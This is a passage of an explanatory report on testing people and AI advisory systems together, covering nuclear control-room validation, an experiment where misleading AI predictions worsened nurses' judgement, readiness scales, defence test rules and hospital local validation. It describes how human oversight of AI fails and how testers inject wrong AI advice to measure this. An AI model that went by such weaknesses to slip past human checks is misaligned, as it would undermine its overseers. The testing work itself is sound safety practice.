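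The alarm and the nurse can also miss the same patients without influencing each other, because some patients' deterioration is hard for both to detect. Suppose one deteriorating patient in ten shows few outward signs. The alarm misses 32% of these patients and 2% of the rest, while the nurse misses 55% and 5%. Their overall miss rates are still 5% and 10%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both miss 0.1 × 0.32 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.05, or about 1.9% of deteriorating patients. This is nearly four times the 0.5% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates. Hiding the alarm's output from the nurse would not reduce these shared misses.

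A joint miss rate of 2.5% is still much better than the 10% the nurse misses alone, but a hospital that stopped there would be assuming that every flagged patient gets help. If nurses also overlook some flags, the total miss rate is 2.5% plus 95% of the share they overlook, so the advantage disappears once they overlook about 8% of flags. In the first hospital, half of the flagged patients got help too late.

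The hospital most needs to know how often nurses miss a patient whom the alarm has also missed. Neither the developer's accuracy test nor a study of nurses working without the alarm can measure this. Measuring it on the ward would also be slow, because the alarm misses only one deteriorating patient in twenty. To observe 100 patients whom the alarm missed, the hospital would need 2,000 deteriorations, which at 20 a month would take more than eight years. In practice, somebody has to simulate the alarm's mistakes and watch what nurses do, as researchers did in the experiments on wrong advice described later.

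## How does the nuclear industry validate crew and control room together?

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for operating experience to show whether a new control room helps operators handle one. Nuclear companies therefore put trained crews into a full simulator of the control room, stage breakdowns and accidents, and measure how the crew and the simulated plant perform. Engineers call this integrated system validation. It tests people, equipment and procedures together before operation, providing the kind of evidence that the hospital's safety case lacked for its claim about the nurses.

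In the United States the test is part of a larger review, in which Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff use a guide, NUREG-0711, to judge the human side of a licence application. Its current version, *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* by O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2012), covers twelve activities, from studying past operating experience to monitoring operators once the plant is running. One of these, verification and validation, has four steps. The applicant chooses a sample of operating conditions, checks the design against the operators' tasks and against design guidelines, runs the integrated test, and resolves the problems found.

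### Why working parts are not enough

The reasoning behind the test comes from *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997), a report for the NRC. Engineers had traditionally treated a complex system as validated once its components had proved reliable. O'Hara and colleagues call this inadequate because a plant's performance depends on how its parts work together, including operators and automatic controls that react to each other.

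The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island illustrates the problem. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system turned to steam and forced more water into the pressuriser, the tank whose level told operators how much water the reactor held. The gauge showed a high level, so the operators believed that the reactor had too much water. A test of the gauge would have found nothing wrong with it. The operators were reading it as their emergency procedure told them to, but the people who wrote the procedure had not foreseen this accident.

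O'Hara and colleagues also point out that testing can show that a design fails but can't prove that it will always work. They therefore assume that performance is unacceptable until the applicant shows otherwise. If they assumed it was acceptable, a small and badly run test would help the applicant, because it would seldom detect a problem.

### Four ways a test can mislead

A good result in the simulator supports a claim about the real plant only under certain conditions, which O'Hara and colleagues group into four forms of validity.

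| Form of validity | What has to be true | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| System representation | The simulator, crews and events resemble the real ones | Instructors take the place of ordinary operators |
| Performance representation | The measures capture what matters for safety | The team records only that the plant stayed within its limits, and misses that the crew was close to being overwhelmed |
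| Test design | The way the team ran the test does not explain the result | A weak crew gets the easy events and a strong crew gets the hard ones |
| Statistical conclusion | The results support a prediction about later performance | The team treats a few narrow passes as proof that every future crew will pass |

The second failure is common because skilled operators can make up for a poor design, at least for a while. The third can get a bad control room approved. If the weak crew copes with the easy events and the strong crew with the hard ones, every run passes, even though the weak crew might have lost control of the plant in a hard event. Repeating the runs with the same crews assigned to the same events would not reveal this.

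### Running the test

The NRC wants the simulator to reproduce the whole control room, including panels that operators don't need for any test event, because nearby displays can affect how they use the ones they do need. The simulator should also show readings with the same delays as in the plant and match the plant's noise and lighting.

The crews should be licensed operators with a realistic spread of experience. The applicant should avoid using members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews with a reputation for being good. Some runs use the smallest crew the plant would have on shift. Participants get much the same training as the plant's future staff and practise until their performance levels off, but do not rehearse the test events.

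Those events include ordinary start-ups, failed instruments, blank displays, power cuts, coolant leaks and a few accidents more severe than the plant's designers had to plan for. O'Hara and colleagues add conditions that make people err, such as fatigue, a sudden rush of signals after a long quiet spell, or a situation the procedure does not quite fit. They warn against favouring events that are easy to simulate, familiar to the crew or certain to end well.

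Suppose, as an invented example, that the main pumps supplying water to the steam generators stop, and the crew has ten minutes to start the backup pumps. The team takes measurements at several levels:

- what happens to the plant, such as its temperatures and pressures and whether a safety system had to step in
- what the crew does, including how soon it starts the backup pumps and how long it spends searching through screens for the right control
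- situation awareness, which is how closely the operators' picture of the plant matches its true condition
- workload, often from the operators' own ratings

Measuring a crew's performance can change it. If an observer stops the crew to ask about the water level, the question may draw an operator's attention to a gauge he had overlooked.

The applicant sets a criterion for each measure in advance and states which measures decide whether the design passes. The other measures help to explain what went wrong. A criterion can come from an engineering requirement, such as the ten minutes, from an existing plant that people accept as safe, from norms built up over many systems, or from expert judgement. An engineering requirement is the firmest basis, but there is rarely one for workload, so teams often have to use comparisons or expert judgement instead.

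Test staff follow a script that includes the answers they give when the crew telephones someone outside the room. Where possible, the staff who deal with the crew do not know which event is coming, so they cannot give hints. Members of the validation team must never have worked on the design, but they may work for the same company, so they can still have an interest in the design passing.

When performance misses a criterion, the team records a human engineering discrepancy. The applicant must resolve any discrepancy in a pass/fail measure before the design is accepted. It can leave some lesser discrepancies uncorrected if it gives a reason, but it has to consider them together, since several small flaws can make one task dangerous. The applicant normally checks each correction with the method that first exposed the problem.

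### Three crews, three events and nine passes

The order of events can also distort the results, because crews improve as they get used to the simulator. O'Hara and colleagues use an example with three crews and three events to show how to spread this effect evenly.

| | First event | Second event | Third event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew 1 | A | B | C |
| Crew 2 | B | C | A |
| Crew 3 | C | A | B |

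Every crew faces every event, and each event comes once in each position. But two of the three crews face B immediately after A, and none faces A immediately after B. If something in A gives a clue to B, those two crews will have just seen it. Using all six possible orders would fix this, but it would need six crews.

Suppose all nine runs are passes. By the zero-failure bound from the previous section, nine independent passes would still allow a failure rate of up to 28% at 95% confidence, because 0.72⁹ is about 0.05. But these runs are not independent, since each crew contributes three. If each crew either always passed or always failed, the test would amount to three trials, and the bound would rise to 63%. The bound is also 63% for any single event, because the team has run each event only three times.

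The team can learn more from measured times than from a count of passes. Suppose nine crews each lose the main pumps and have ten minutes to start the backup pumps. They take four minutes on average, with a standard deviation of one minute. If the times follow a bell curve, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that at least 99% of crews would finish within about eight minutes. If the average were eight minutes with the same standard deviation, all nine crews could still pass, but the calculation would give about twelve minutes, which is over the limit. This is a good reason for the NRC's advice to allow a margin of error.

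The bell curve, however, describes crews that understand the event and differ only in speed. A crew that misreads the event may never start the pumps, and nine ordinary response times are poor evidence of how often that would happen.

O'Hara and colleagues accept that testing more crews would give more confidence but would be expensive. They expect a reviewer to look for agreement between the test, the design analyses and the other checks, rather than base approval on the test alone. That is sensible, but it means a successful validation is one piece of evidence among several and cannot supply a reliability figure.

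Some pressures are also hard to reproduce in a simulator. In 1985, an operator at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio did not start an emergency cooling method that the procedures called for. It would have released radioactive water inside the containment building and shut the plant for a long clean-up. Using the method in a simulator has no such consequences. O'Hara and colleagues add that the test does not usually cover organisational influences such as safety culture, so it would probably miss the effects of a manager later cutting the night shift.

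### What published validations report

NuScale, an American developer of small reactors, wanted to run up to twelve of them from one control room. Keeping an operator at the controls of each reactor would have taken up to twelve people. NuScale instead proposed a minimum crew of six: three senior operators and three reactor operators. It first tested this crew in three demanding scenarios, which included changing conditions on several reactors at once and failures in systems that the reactors share. It then carried out an integrated system validation. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, accepted the smaller crew on the results of both sets of tests, according to *Human Factors Engineering*, a chapter of its 2020 safety evaluation.

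NRC staff also reviewed the scenarios and test plan before the validation, while NuScale could still correct its method. The NRC later held an audit to check that design changes made after the tests had not undermined the results. The case shows that testing people and equipment together can decide whether a plant may depart from the usual staffing rule. But NuScale's method for choosing the most challenging conditions is proprietary, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the tests were.

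Braarud, Svengren and colleagues (2019) describe a lighter version for new turbine controls and modernised control rooms at four reactors on three Duke Energy sites. The test used a few targeted scenarios, expert observers, simple rating scales and interviews with the crews. The ratings agreed with the experts' observations, and Duke's managers found the discrepancies relevant and dealt with them satisfactorily. This is encouraging evidence that a modest test finds problems worth fixing, but it does not show how many problems the test missed or whether operators made fewer mistakes afterwards.

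### Testing earlier

Boring and Lau (2015), in *Verification and Validation of Digitally Upgraded Control Rooms*, object that the industry concentrates too much on the final test. By then the applicant has designed the screens, written the procedures and trained the crews, so a serious finding is expensive to act on and there is pressure to explain it away. A single final test also suits older plants badly because they tend to replace their controls a few at a time. Boring and Lau add that regulators want conclusive results about operators' performance, which the methods cannot always supply. They propose evaluating the design throughout development, starting with quick, cheap studies, and combining all the evidence in a safety case.

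The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an international body within the OECD, has developed a similar idea. Its report *Multi-Stage Validation of Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019) describes a series of coordinated validations in place of one large test at the end. A company might first test the alarm screens with a few operators, then part of the control room, and finally the whole room. The NEA expects this to reduce risks in the design process and increase confidence in the results. That expectation is based on the consensus a task group reached after a workshop with independent experts, not on measured effects.

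Testing in stages does more to address the complaint that testing comes too late than the complaint that samples are too small. Three stages of nine clean runs make 27, which would lower the bound from 28% to about 10.5% if the design stayed the same and the runs were independent. But early tests are meant to lead to design changes, and once the design changes, the earlier runs are no longer tests of the current control room. The NRC also advises against reusing participants, so every operator who helps in an early stage leaves one fewer for the final test.

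### AI in the control loop

Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, asks how this tradition should deal with AI. Bye, who works on the Halden project, a long-running nuclear research programme in Norway, first separates uses of AI inside the control loop from those outside it. The loop is everything that directly influences the plant's state in real time, including the operators. An AI that helps engineers plan maintenance is outside the loop, and the engineers usually have time to check its output. An AI that filters alarms, suggests a diagnosis or guides operators through a procedure is inside it.

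The boundary can shift without anyone deciding to move it. For example, engineers might use a language model to search old incident reports, which poses little risk. If operators begin to consult the same tool during an incident, it becomes part of the control loop and needs the same scrutiny as any other advisory system.

Bye argues that verification and validation requirements should depend on what the user does with the output, and should stay the same whatever technology produces it. AI engineers may talk about systems that answer correctly 94% of the time, whereas nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. Bye concludes that AI must not enter the control loop without human oversight, and that companies should design the human-AI team early and test it in simulation before use.

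Suppose an AI diagnoses events correctly 94% of the time, and crews notice the error in all nine simulator runs where its diagnosis is wrong. Their true rate of missing such errors could still be 28%. Crews could then be acting on a wrong diagnosis in about one event in 60, since 0.06 × 0.28 is about 0.017. To reduce that to one in a million, crews would have to miss no more than one wrong diagnosis in 60,000, and demonstrating this would take about 180,000 runs without a miss.

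The safety claim therefore cannot depend on crew oversight alone. Bye suggests architectures in which the claim depends on conventional systems, such as automatic shutdown, while the AI has limited inputs and outputs and cannot cause unacceptable consequences when it fails. Adelard reached much the same conclusion about AI components in general. The simulator test is still necessary, because a crew that follows bad advice from the AI can make an event much worse before the shutdown system acts.

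The NRC is adapting its reviews to highly automated reactors. Its draft guidance, *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2024), explains that NUREG-0711 was meant for large water-cooled reactors and may not suit designs that need few or no operators. Reviewers would instead characterise each plant, identify the features that matter most for human performance, and choose which of the applicant's activities to examine and by which standards. The NRC finalised the accompanying licensing rule, Part 53, in 2026 (Morrow and Hughes Green, *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, 2026). How closely the NRC reviews human factors under this rule depends partly on whether a plant needs its operators to bring an accident under control.

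This is a reasonable way to direct effort, but it depends on that classification being correct. If a developer wrongly concludes that the plant can stay safe without operator action, reviewers may ask for less of the testing that could expose the mistake. The NRC has also published reports on remote and autonomous operation this year. Morrow and Hughes Green describe further research on both, and on dividing work between people and machines, but do not mention a procedure for testing crews with AI that advises them.

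### Adding wrong advice to the test

The events O'Hara and colleagues list include failed instruments and lost displays. A company could cover these by switching the AI off during a run, so the crew would never face wrong advice from it. But a wrong diagnosis in clear, confident language is harder to notice than a blank screen. The test therefore needs events in which testers make the AI give plausible but wrong advice, such as attributing falling pressure to a faulty sensor when the plant is losing coolant.

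The AI's advice must also be right in many of the runs. Crews in a simulator already expect trouble, and if the advice is always wrong they will soon ignore it. Their behaviour would then poorly predict how a crew acts after months of good advice. Joint activity testing, which the next section explains, measures people and AI together across good, middling and bad advice.

Testing three events with both right and wrong advice makes the test larger, because it creates six conditions. A crew will recognise an event it has already met, so each crew should get only one version of each event. With six crews, three could get wrong advice on event A and right advice on event B, while the other three get the reverse. Each condition would then have only three runs, which could reveal a gross weakness but would be too few to measure how often crews fail.

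Language models can give different answers to the same question, so two crews might not face the same test. To prevent this, the team could give every crew the same recording of incorrect advice. It would also need some runs with the live model to see whether the recorded mistakes resemble its actual mistakes.

Bye points out that users can trust a system that gives wrong answers and distrust one that is always right. The pass criteria should therefore cover both how often a crew follows bad advice and how often it rejects good advice. In the pump example, the crew would still have to start the backup pumps within ten minutes when the AI advises against it. A comparison with runs without any AI would show whether the advice helps overall.

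Bye suggests what he calls a "wild idea": giving operators good and bad advice in random order during normal work, so that they have to stay active and keep checking. This would be useful practice in a simulator, but in a running plant each piece of bad advice would be another chance for a tired crew to do the wrong thing. The company would also have to validate that arrangement.

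## What happens to people's judgement when the AI is wrong, and how is that tested?

The earlier calculation of shared errors assumed that a silent alarm makes a nurse check a deteriorating patient less carefully. In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University measured how AI advice changes nurses' judgement. Accurate advice improved it considerably, but misleading advice worsened it by more.

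### The nurse experiment

The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each took the role of a nurse monitoring patients remotely, and reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), participants always saw the patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied what the AI added to this display:

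- nothing
- a prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- annotations highlighting the data most relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants then rated their concern for the patient on a scale up to 10. High concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others counted as good judgement. Concern is a reasonable measure because Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign*, found that nurses' worry about patients on four hospital units predicted deterioration within 24 hours.

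*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53 to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

Judgement can worsen by more than 100% because the researchers expressed the change in concern as a percentage of how well participants could tell emergencies from other cases without AI. Suppose that nurses without AI give emergency patients an average concern rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of 3 points. If an accurate prediction raises their concern for an emergency patient from 7 to 8.8, their judgement has improved by 1.8 / 3, or 60%. If a misleading prediction lowers it from 7 to 3.7, their judgement has worsened by 3.3 / 3, or 110%, and they are less worried about an emergency patient than they would be about a non-emergency patient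 without AI. The figure does not mean that they made 110% more mistakes.

The percentages also describe the two extremes of AI performance, so they don't show that AI does more harm than good overall. If an alarm performed at its best for nine patients in ten and at its worst for the tenth, the illustrative figures of a 60% improvement and a 110% decline would average out to a 43% improvement (0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 110). The average would reach zero only if the alarm was at its worst for about 35% of patients.

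The nurses and the algorithm had different strengths, and nurses without AI easily assessed some patients whom the algorithm struggled with. But when those same patients came with a misleading prediction, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. The usual argument for human oversight is that people and AI make different mistakes, so each can catch the other's, but here the people lost their advantage in the cases where the AI needed correcting.

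### Why the annotations did not help

Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo's explanation is that the bar overwhelmed any effect the annotations had, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction.

Further analysis suggested that participants could not reliably tell whether a prediction was right. The researchers think the AI changed how participants assessed the patient in the first place, and do not blame a lack of effort or a conscious decision to leave the judgement to the AI. If so, telling nurses to double-check may achieve little, because their second assessment would be skewed in the same way.

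The participants followed the prediction even though they had the patient's data in front of them. This raises doubts about the US rule that exempts some decision-support software from device regulation partly because a clinician can independently review the basis of its advice. It is also a reason for the hospital alarm to show "no current score" when the readings are old, rather than the old score with a small warning beside it, because the nurse could still follow the number.

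### How far the result carries

Students made up 97% of participants, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show how experienced staff would respond. The analysis adjusted for clinical experience, and the researchers add that, across studies, neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. A hospital therefore can't assume that its senior nurses would be unaffected by those mistakes, but this experiment alone doesn't show that they would do as badly as students.

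Ten cases also give people little time to learn when a tool tends to be wrong. After months on a ward, nurses might discover which patients the alarm gets wrong, or they might stop checking it because it is usually right. Learning from experience would be slow because emergencies are rare. Romero-Brufau and colleagues recorded 169 of the events they were tracking in 31,159 patient-shifts, or about one per 184 patient-shifts.

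The participants worked from records, so they couldn't see whether a patient looked grey or confused. On a ward, those signs might help nurses catch some of the patients the alarm misses. The experiment better represents remote monitoring, where the nurse has little more information than the AI. All the participants also saw the prediction as a red bar, and a less prominent display might have influenced them less.

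Rayo says that having 462 participants gives the team high confidence in its findings. That confidence applies mainly to how people respond to these ten patients. The results for each level of AI performance come from only a handful of cases, and recruiting more nurses would not show whether the findings hold for other patients.

The same laboratory has run similar studies of real technologies for five years, mostly with 20 to 30 participants. Its researchers report repeatedly finding that AI improved performance when it was right and worsened it when it was wrong. This makes the nurse result less likely to be a fluke, though the same finding from an independent team using a different method would be stronger evidence.

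### Running a joint activity test

Morey, Rayo and Woods call their method joint activity testing. Like integrated system validation, it presents people with realistic events, but it deliberately includes the AI's mistakes. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) gives two minimum requirements: evaluating people and AI together, and covering the full range of AI performance.

Testers first run the alarm on past patients whose outcomes they know, and sort the patients by how well the alarm did. They then pick several patients from each part of the range, including some who deteriorated and some who did not. Real mistakes are better than invented ones, which may be easier or harder to spot than those the alarm makes. Cases where the alarm does badly should be far more common in the test than on the ward, or there will be too few to learn from.

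The test setting also needs to resemble the work. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US review of research, recommends observing and interviewing practitioners to learn what their work involves. It cites an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease as an example of what goes wrong when developers overlook this. Observing nurses who use the alarm might show that they usually see the score while doing something else. A test in a quiet room with one screen would then be too easy.

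Next, the hospital tests nurses with and without the alarm. As with the reactor crews, no nurse should see the same case twice, so half the nurses see a patient with the score and half without it, and the groups swap for the next patient. The hospital should record how worried the nurses are and what they do, such as whether they call a doctor and how quickly.

Testers need to measure whether the alarm helps nurses rather than rely on asking them. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 experiment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the experiment shows how wrong people can be about their own performance.

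A fairly small test can reveal a serious problem. Suppose 20 nurses judge a deteriorating patient with the alarm and 20 without it, and 80% of those without the alarm call a doctor in time, compared with 30% of those with it. The margin of error on that 50-point difference is about 27 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the test would detect the problem. If 70% of the nurses with the alarm called in time, the 10-point difference would be within the margin of error, so a test of this size can't show that the alarm does no harm.

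### How an average can hide a dangerous group

The hospital should report the results for each case before calculating any average. The following illustration uses the test results to show how many of 1,000 deteriorating patients would get a doctor in time.

| How the alarm does | Patients | In time without the alarm | In time with the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 800 | 560 (70%) | 720 (90%) |
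| Moderately | 150 | 105 (70%) | 108 (72%) |
| Badly | 50 | 40 (80%) | 15 (30%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 705 (70.5%) | 843 (84.3%) |

A brochure could truthfully say that the alarm raises timely responses from 70.5% to 84.3% without mentioning that, in the group where it does badly, 25 patients who would have got help in time no longer do. This could happen if these 50 patients all took beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart. Their pulse wouldn't rise in the way the alarm is designed to detect, so it would give them low scores. Nurses without the alarm would recognise most of them from other signs.

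The average also depends on the mix of cases in the test. If there are equal numbers of each kind, the average falls from 73% without the alarm to 64% with it, so the same nurses now appear to do worse with the alarm. To predict the effect on the ward, the hospital has to weight each row by how common those patients are, which it may know only roughly for the rarest group.

The hospital then decides whether to accept the alarm, redesign the arrangement or reject it. It should set its criteria before it sees the results, for instance that no group of patients may do much worse than without the alarm. The alarm as it is would fail this criterion, but rejecting it would give up a net gain of 138 timely responses per 1,000 patients. The hospital could remove the score for everyone on beta blockers and rely on the nurses' assessment. This should restore the 25 lost responses, but other patients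 on the drugs would lose an alarm that works for them. If 100 patients in the top row also take beta blockers, their timely responses would fall from 90 to 70, and the redesign would gain only five overall. It might still be the fairer choice, since it leaves no group worse off than before the alarm.

Any redesign needs another test with new cases. Morey and colleagues warn that patching the failures a test reveals is not enough, because every test misses some weaknesses and a patch can create new ones. They recommend helping people recognise and recover from failures nobody anticipated. One of their draft design principles is that a machine should show people where it does not match the world, even when it cannot detect the mismatch itself. This is hard to do, given how little the annotations helped. The hospital could try having nurses record their own concern before the score appears,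 which would at least preserve an independent judgement to compare with the score. It would need a further test to find out whether nurses then stick to that judgement when the score is wrong.

AI Frontiers reports that every technology the laboratory tested looked impressive in isolation, which put organisations under pressure to deploy it, but that every test revealed significant vulnerabilities. The organisations used the results to decide whether to accept the technology, reject it or invest further in it. The developers of the method wrote this account, and they don't report whether those decisions prevented any harm. They acknowledge that joint activity tests are slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm, and need considerable expertise. They are writing software and a step-by-step guide so that more people can run simple versions early in development.

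### Human Readiness Levels

A joint activity test covers one part of preparing a system for the people who will use it. The Human Readiness Level scale tracks the whole process. It mirrors the Technology Readiness Levels, which grew out of NASA's work and rate a technology from 1 (researchers have observed the basic principles) to 9 (the technology has succeeded in real operations). A technology can be near the top of that scale and still not be ready for people to use. The wording below follows See (2020), a presentation on the draft standard, and the alarm examples are invented.

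| Level | What the team has done | Example for the hospital alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identified people's relevant abilities, limits and risks | A list of the tasks that already compete for a night nurse's attention |
| 2 | Described how people will use the system and set design principles | A plan for who answers a flag |
| 3 | Set requirements for supporting human performance | Nurses must be able to see how old each reading is |
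| 4 | Modelled and tested parts of the design, and compared options | Nurses try three screen layouts |
| 5 | Had users evaluate prototypes in relevant simulations | Nurses use a prototype in a simulated night shift |
| 6 | Matured the design through performance data and realistic simulation | The team revises the screen after measuring missed flags |
| 7 | Tested the design in its working environment with representative users | Ward nurses use it on the ward's own computers |
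| 8 | Tested, validated and approved the performance of people and system together | Nurses reach flagged patients in time with the finished product |
| 9 | Seen successful use across the full range of conditions, with monitoring | Response times hold up through the winter |

A team works out its level by answering yes/no questions, of which the 2020 version has 74. One Level 1 question is whether the team has identified potential key characteristics of the users. Each level specifies exit criteria, which the team must meet before moving on, and the supporting evidence. Without the evidence, a team under pressure could answer "yes" to everything. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved the scale as a standard in September 2021, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Technical Standards* page.

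In *Understanding Human Readiness Levels*, Salazar, See and colleagues describe how a working group of nearly 30 specialists had earlier evaluated the Human Readiness Level scale. Members chose past projects with a known problem with human use and looked for the first question on the scale that would have revealed it. About 15 members worked through examples together, including one about a Coast Guard vessel, and rated how easy the scale was to use. Members also worked alone on a separate project, and the group compared their choice of question with an expert's. The group found that the scale's contents matched existing standards well, including the nuclear regulator's NUREG-0711.

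This is fairly weak evidence. The members knew that every project had a problem, and they picked projects whose outcome they knew first-hand. Finding the question that would have revealed a known problem is much easier than answering 74 questions about a new system and noticing that something is wrong. The exercise included no trouble-free projects, so it couldn't show how often the scale raises a false concern. The people testing the scale were helping to develop it, and Salazar and colleagues describe the tests of ease of use and agreement without reporting the scores. The scale's agreement with other standards shows that it covers familiar topics, but not that projects with higher levels have fewer accidents.

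A more basic objection is that the scale includes no method for reaching Level 8. That level requires a team to have fully tested people and system together, but its definition doesn't specify how many nurses to test, which AI mistakes to include or how many missed patients would be too many. A hospital could test its nurses only on patients whom the alarm scores correctly and believe it had reached Level 8.

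The objection is fair, but the scale has a more modest purpose. Salazar and colleagues present it as a way to summarise the results of more detailed methods in a single number for managers, and the 2021 standard adds guidance and worked examples. The number can be useful early on. Staff at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, found that their own product development tended to neglect users and involve little or no advice from human factors specialists. A manager who sees a technology at Level 7 and its human readiness at Level 2 has a reason to ask why human readiness is behind. But the assessor still has to look at the tests behind the number, and joint activity testing could provide some of them from Level 5 onwards.

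### What the US Defense Department requires

The US military has gone further than most organisations in requiring tests of people with AI. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024 and sets procedures for operational testing, which examines whether a system works in realistic military use. Testers must assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it goes beyond its expected limits, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour in time to prevent a bad outcome. The test plan must also include a separate strategy for evaluating people and machines as a team.

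Some of the rules about data would help with a joint activity test. As in AMLAS, testers keep a set of cases hidden from the developer. The cases must resemble real operations, include unfamiliar examples and allow for erroneous inputs. Testers can also simulate rare and dangerous conditions. But the manual doesn't set a pass mark for how often a user must catch an error, or a minimum number of users to test.

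It also excludes generative AI and models that learn by trial and reward until testing procedures for them mature. Those exclusions now matter a good deal because agentic AI, which carries out a series of actions towards a goal, usually relies on generative models. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, includes agentic AI among the department's uses that it examined.

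Two later Department of Defense guidebooks, both published in 2025, cover testing during development. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* calls for early tests of teamwork between people and machines and of calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how well the system performs, arguing that this avoids costly rework. The *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* acknowledges that the department's models and measures for such teamwork are "not yet comprehensive or mature". *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) similarly argues that tests must include the human's effect on performance and that the standards and metrics for doing so are still missing.

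The office that oversees operational testing also has fewer people to check the work. It had 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025 and 30 a month later, after the Secretary of Defense ordered cuts. By January 2026 it had 45, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of programmes on its oversight list, which is not limited to AI, fell from 265 to 173 in a year, for several reasons. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes.

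Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the department's separate office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026. The department's January 2026 strategy prioritises developing AI faster. A requirement to test whether users notice errors offers limited protection if nobody has time to examine the tests.

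### The proposed standard for testing people with AI

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) wants to supply some of the missing methods through a standard called Human-AI Systems Test and Evaluation (HAISTE). HFES's *Proposed Standard* (August 2025) says that testing must consider whether people can achieve their goals with the AI, whether they notice and respond properly when it is inaccurate, and whether its presence changes their performance in unintended ways. The nurse experiment measured such unintended changes and showed why testing the AI alone would have missed them.

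The planned standard would cover choosing scenarios, building test facilities, selecting measures and training users. It would also set out tests for different Human Readiness Levels, which could answer part of the objection to that scale. It would leave software security, privacy, legal compliance, and verification and validation of the AI by itself to other standards. The society describes it as industry guidance, so a developer would not have to follow it unless a regulator or customer required it.

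A working group of 12 people from the Defense Department, industry and universities began work in October 2024. When the society announced the proposal, the group was still working on an initial outline. Organisations had until 4 September 2025 to volunteer for the formal review. In spring 2026 the society's standards page listed the 2021 Human Readiness Level standard and a new draft on computer workstations, but no draft of HAISTE. Before ANSI can approve HAISTE, the society must show evidence of consensus under its *Procedures for Canvass* (2024).

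An ISO working group has drafted a related standard, ISO/IEC 25880, on how organisations should put teamwork between people and AI into practice, but it is still at an early stage. A hospital choosing an alarm now would have to design its own test of staff and alarm together, decide how many missed patients are too many, and persuade an assessor that both choices are sound.

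## What should an organisation check before it adopts an AI system?

A hospital choosing an alarm usually has the developer's test report and perhaps a regulator's approval, but no evidence of how the alarm works with its own patients and nurses. It can gather that evidence in five steps: define how the alarm will be used, test it on the hospital's past records, run a silent trial on live data, introduce it on one ward under supervision, and measure its effect on care. The last four steps are local validation, or testing an AI system with the adopting organisation's own data, staff and workflow. Later steps cost more and expose patients to more risk, so it is better to reject a bad product early.

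### From past records to a working ward

To define the use, the hospital writes down which patients the alarm will cover, who will see the score, what that person should do and how soon, and what the alarm will replace. This needs no data, but it can rule out a product. Suppose the developer tested the alarm on wards that measure blood pressure every four hours, but this hospital measures it every eight hours at night. The hospital then has to change its rounds or look for another product. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* (Borycki, Peute and colleagues, 2025) lists such mismatches among the known safety problems in buying healthcare AI. The hospital should also set its pass marks at this stage.

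Next, the hospital replays its own past records through the alarm. If 20 patients deteriorate each month (all alarm figures are still illustrative), two years of records contain 480 such patients. If the alarm flags 72% of them, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the hospital can be fairly sure that it won't get the 85% in the developer's report. It can also try different thresholds, count the flags each would produce and compare results across groups of patients, without interrupting nurses.

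But stored records can hide delays in data entry. If a nurse takes a blood pressure at 2 a.m. and types it in at 5 a.m., the record may show it as available at 2 a.m. The replay would then count a warning that the alarm could not have given that early.

A silent trial exposes this problem because the alarm runs on live data as they arrive, but the people making decisions do not see its scores. It can also reveal broken data links and changes in patients or equipment. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a severe case, in which a model predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage. The model's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 at the start of the silent trial. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient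 without it, so a perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The researchers traced the drop to differences in the infants' ages, in which kidney was affected and in the image format. After they dealt with these, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91.

A silent trial is also the last chance to collect a baseline, because nobody acts on the flags yet. The hospital can count how many flagged patients doctors were already treating, since the alarm would add little for them.

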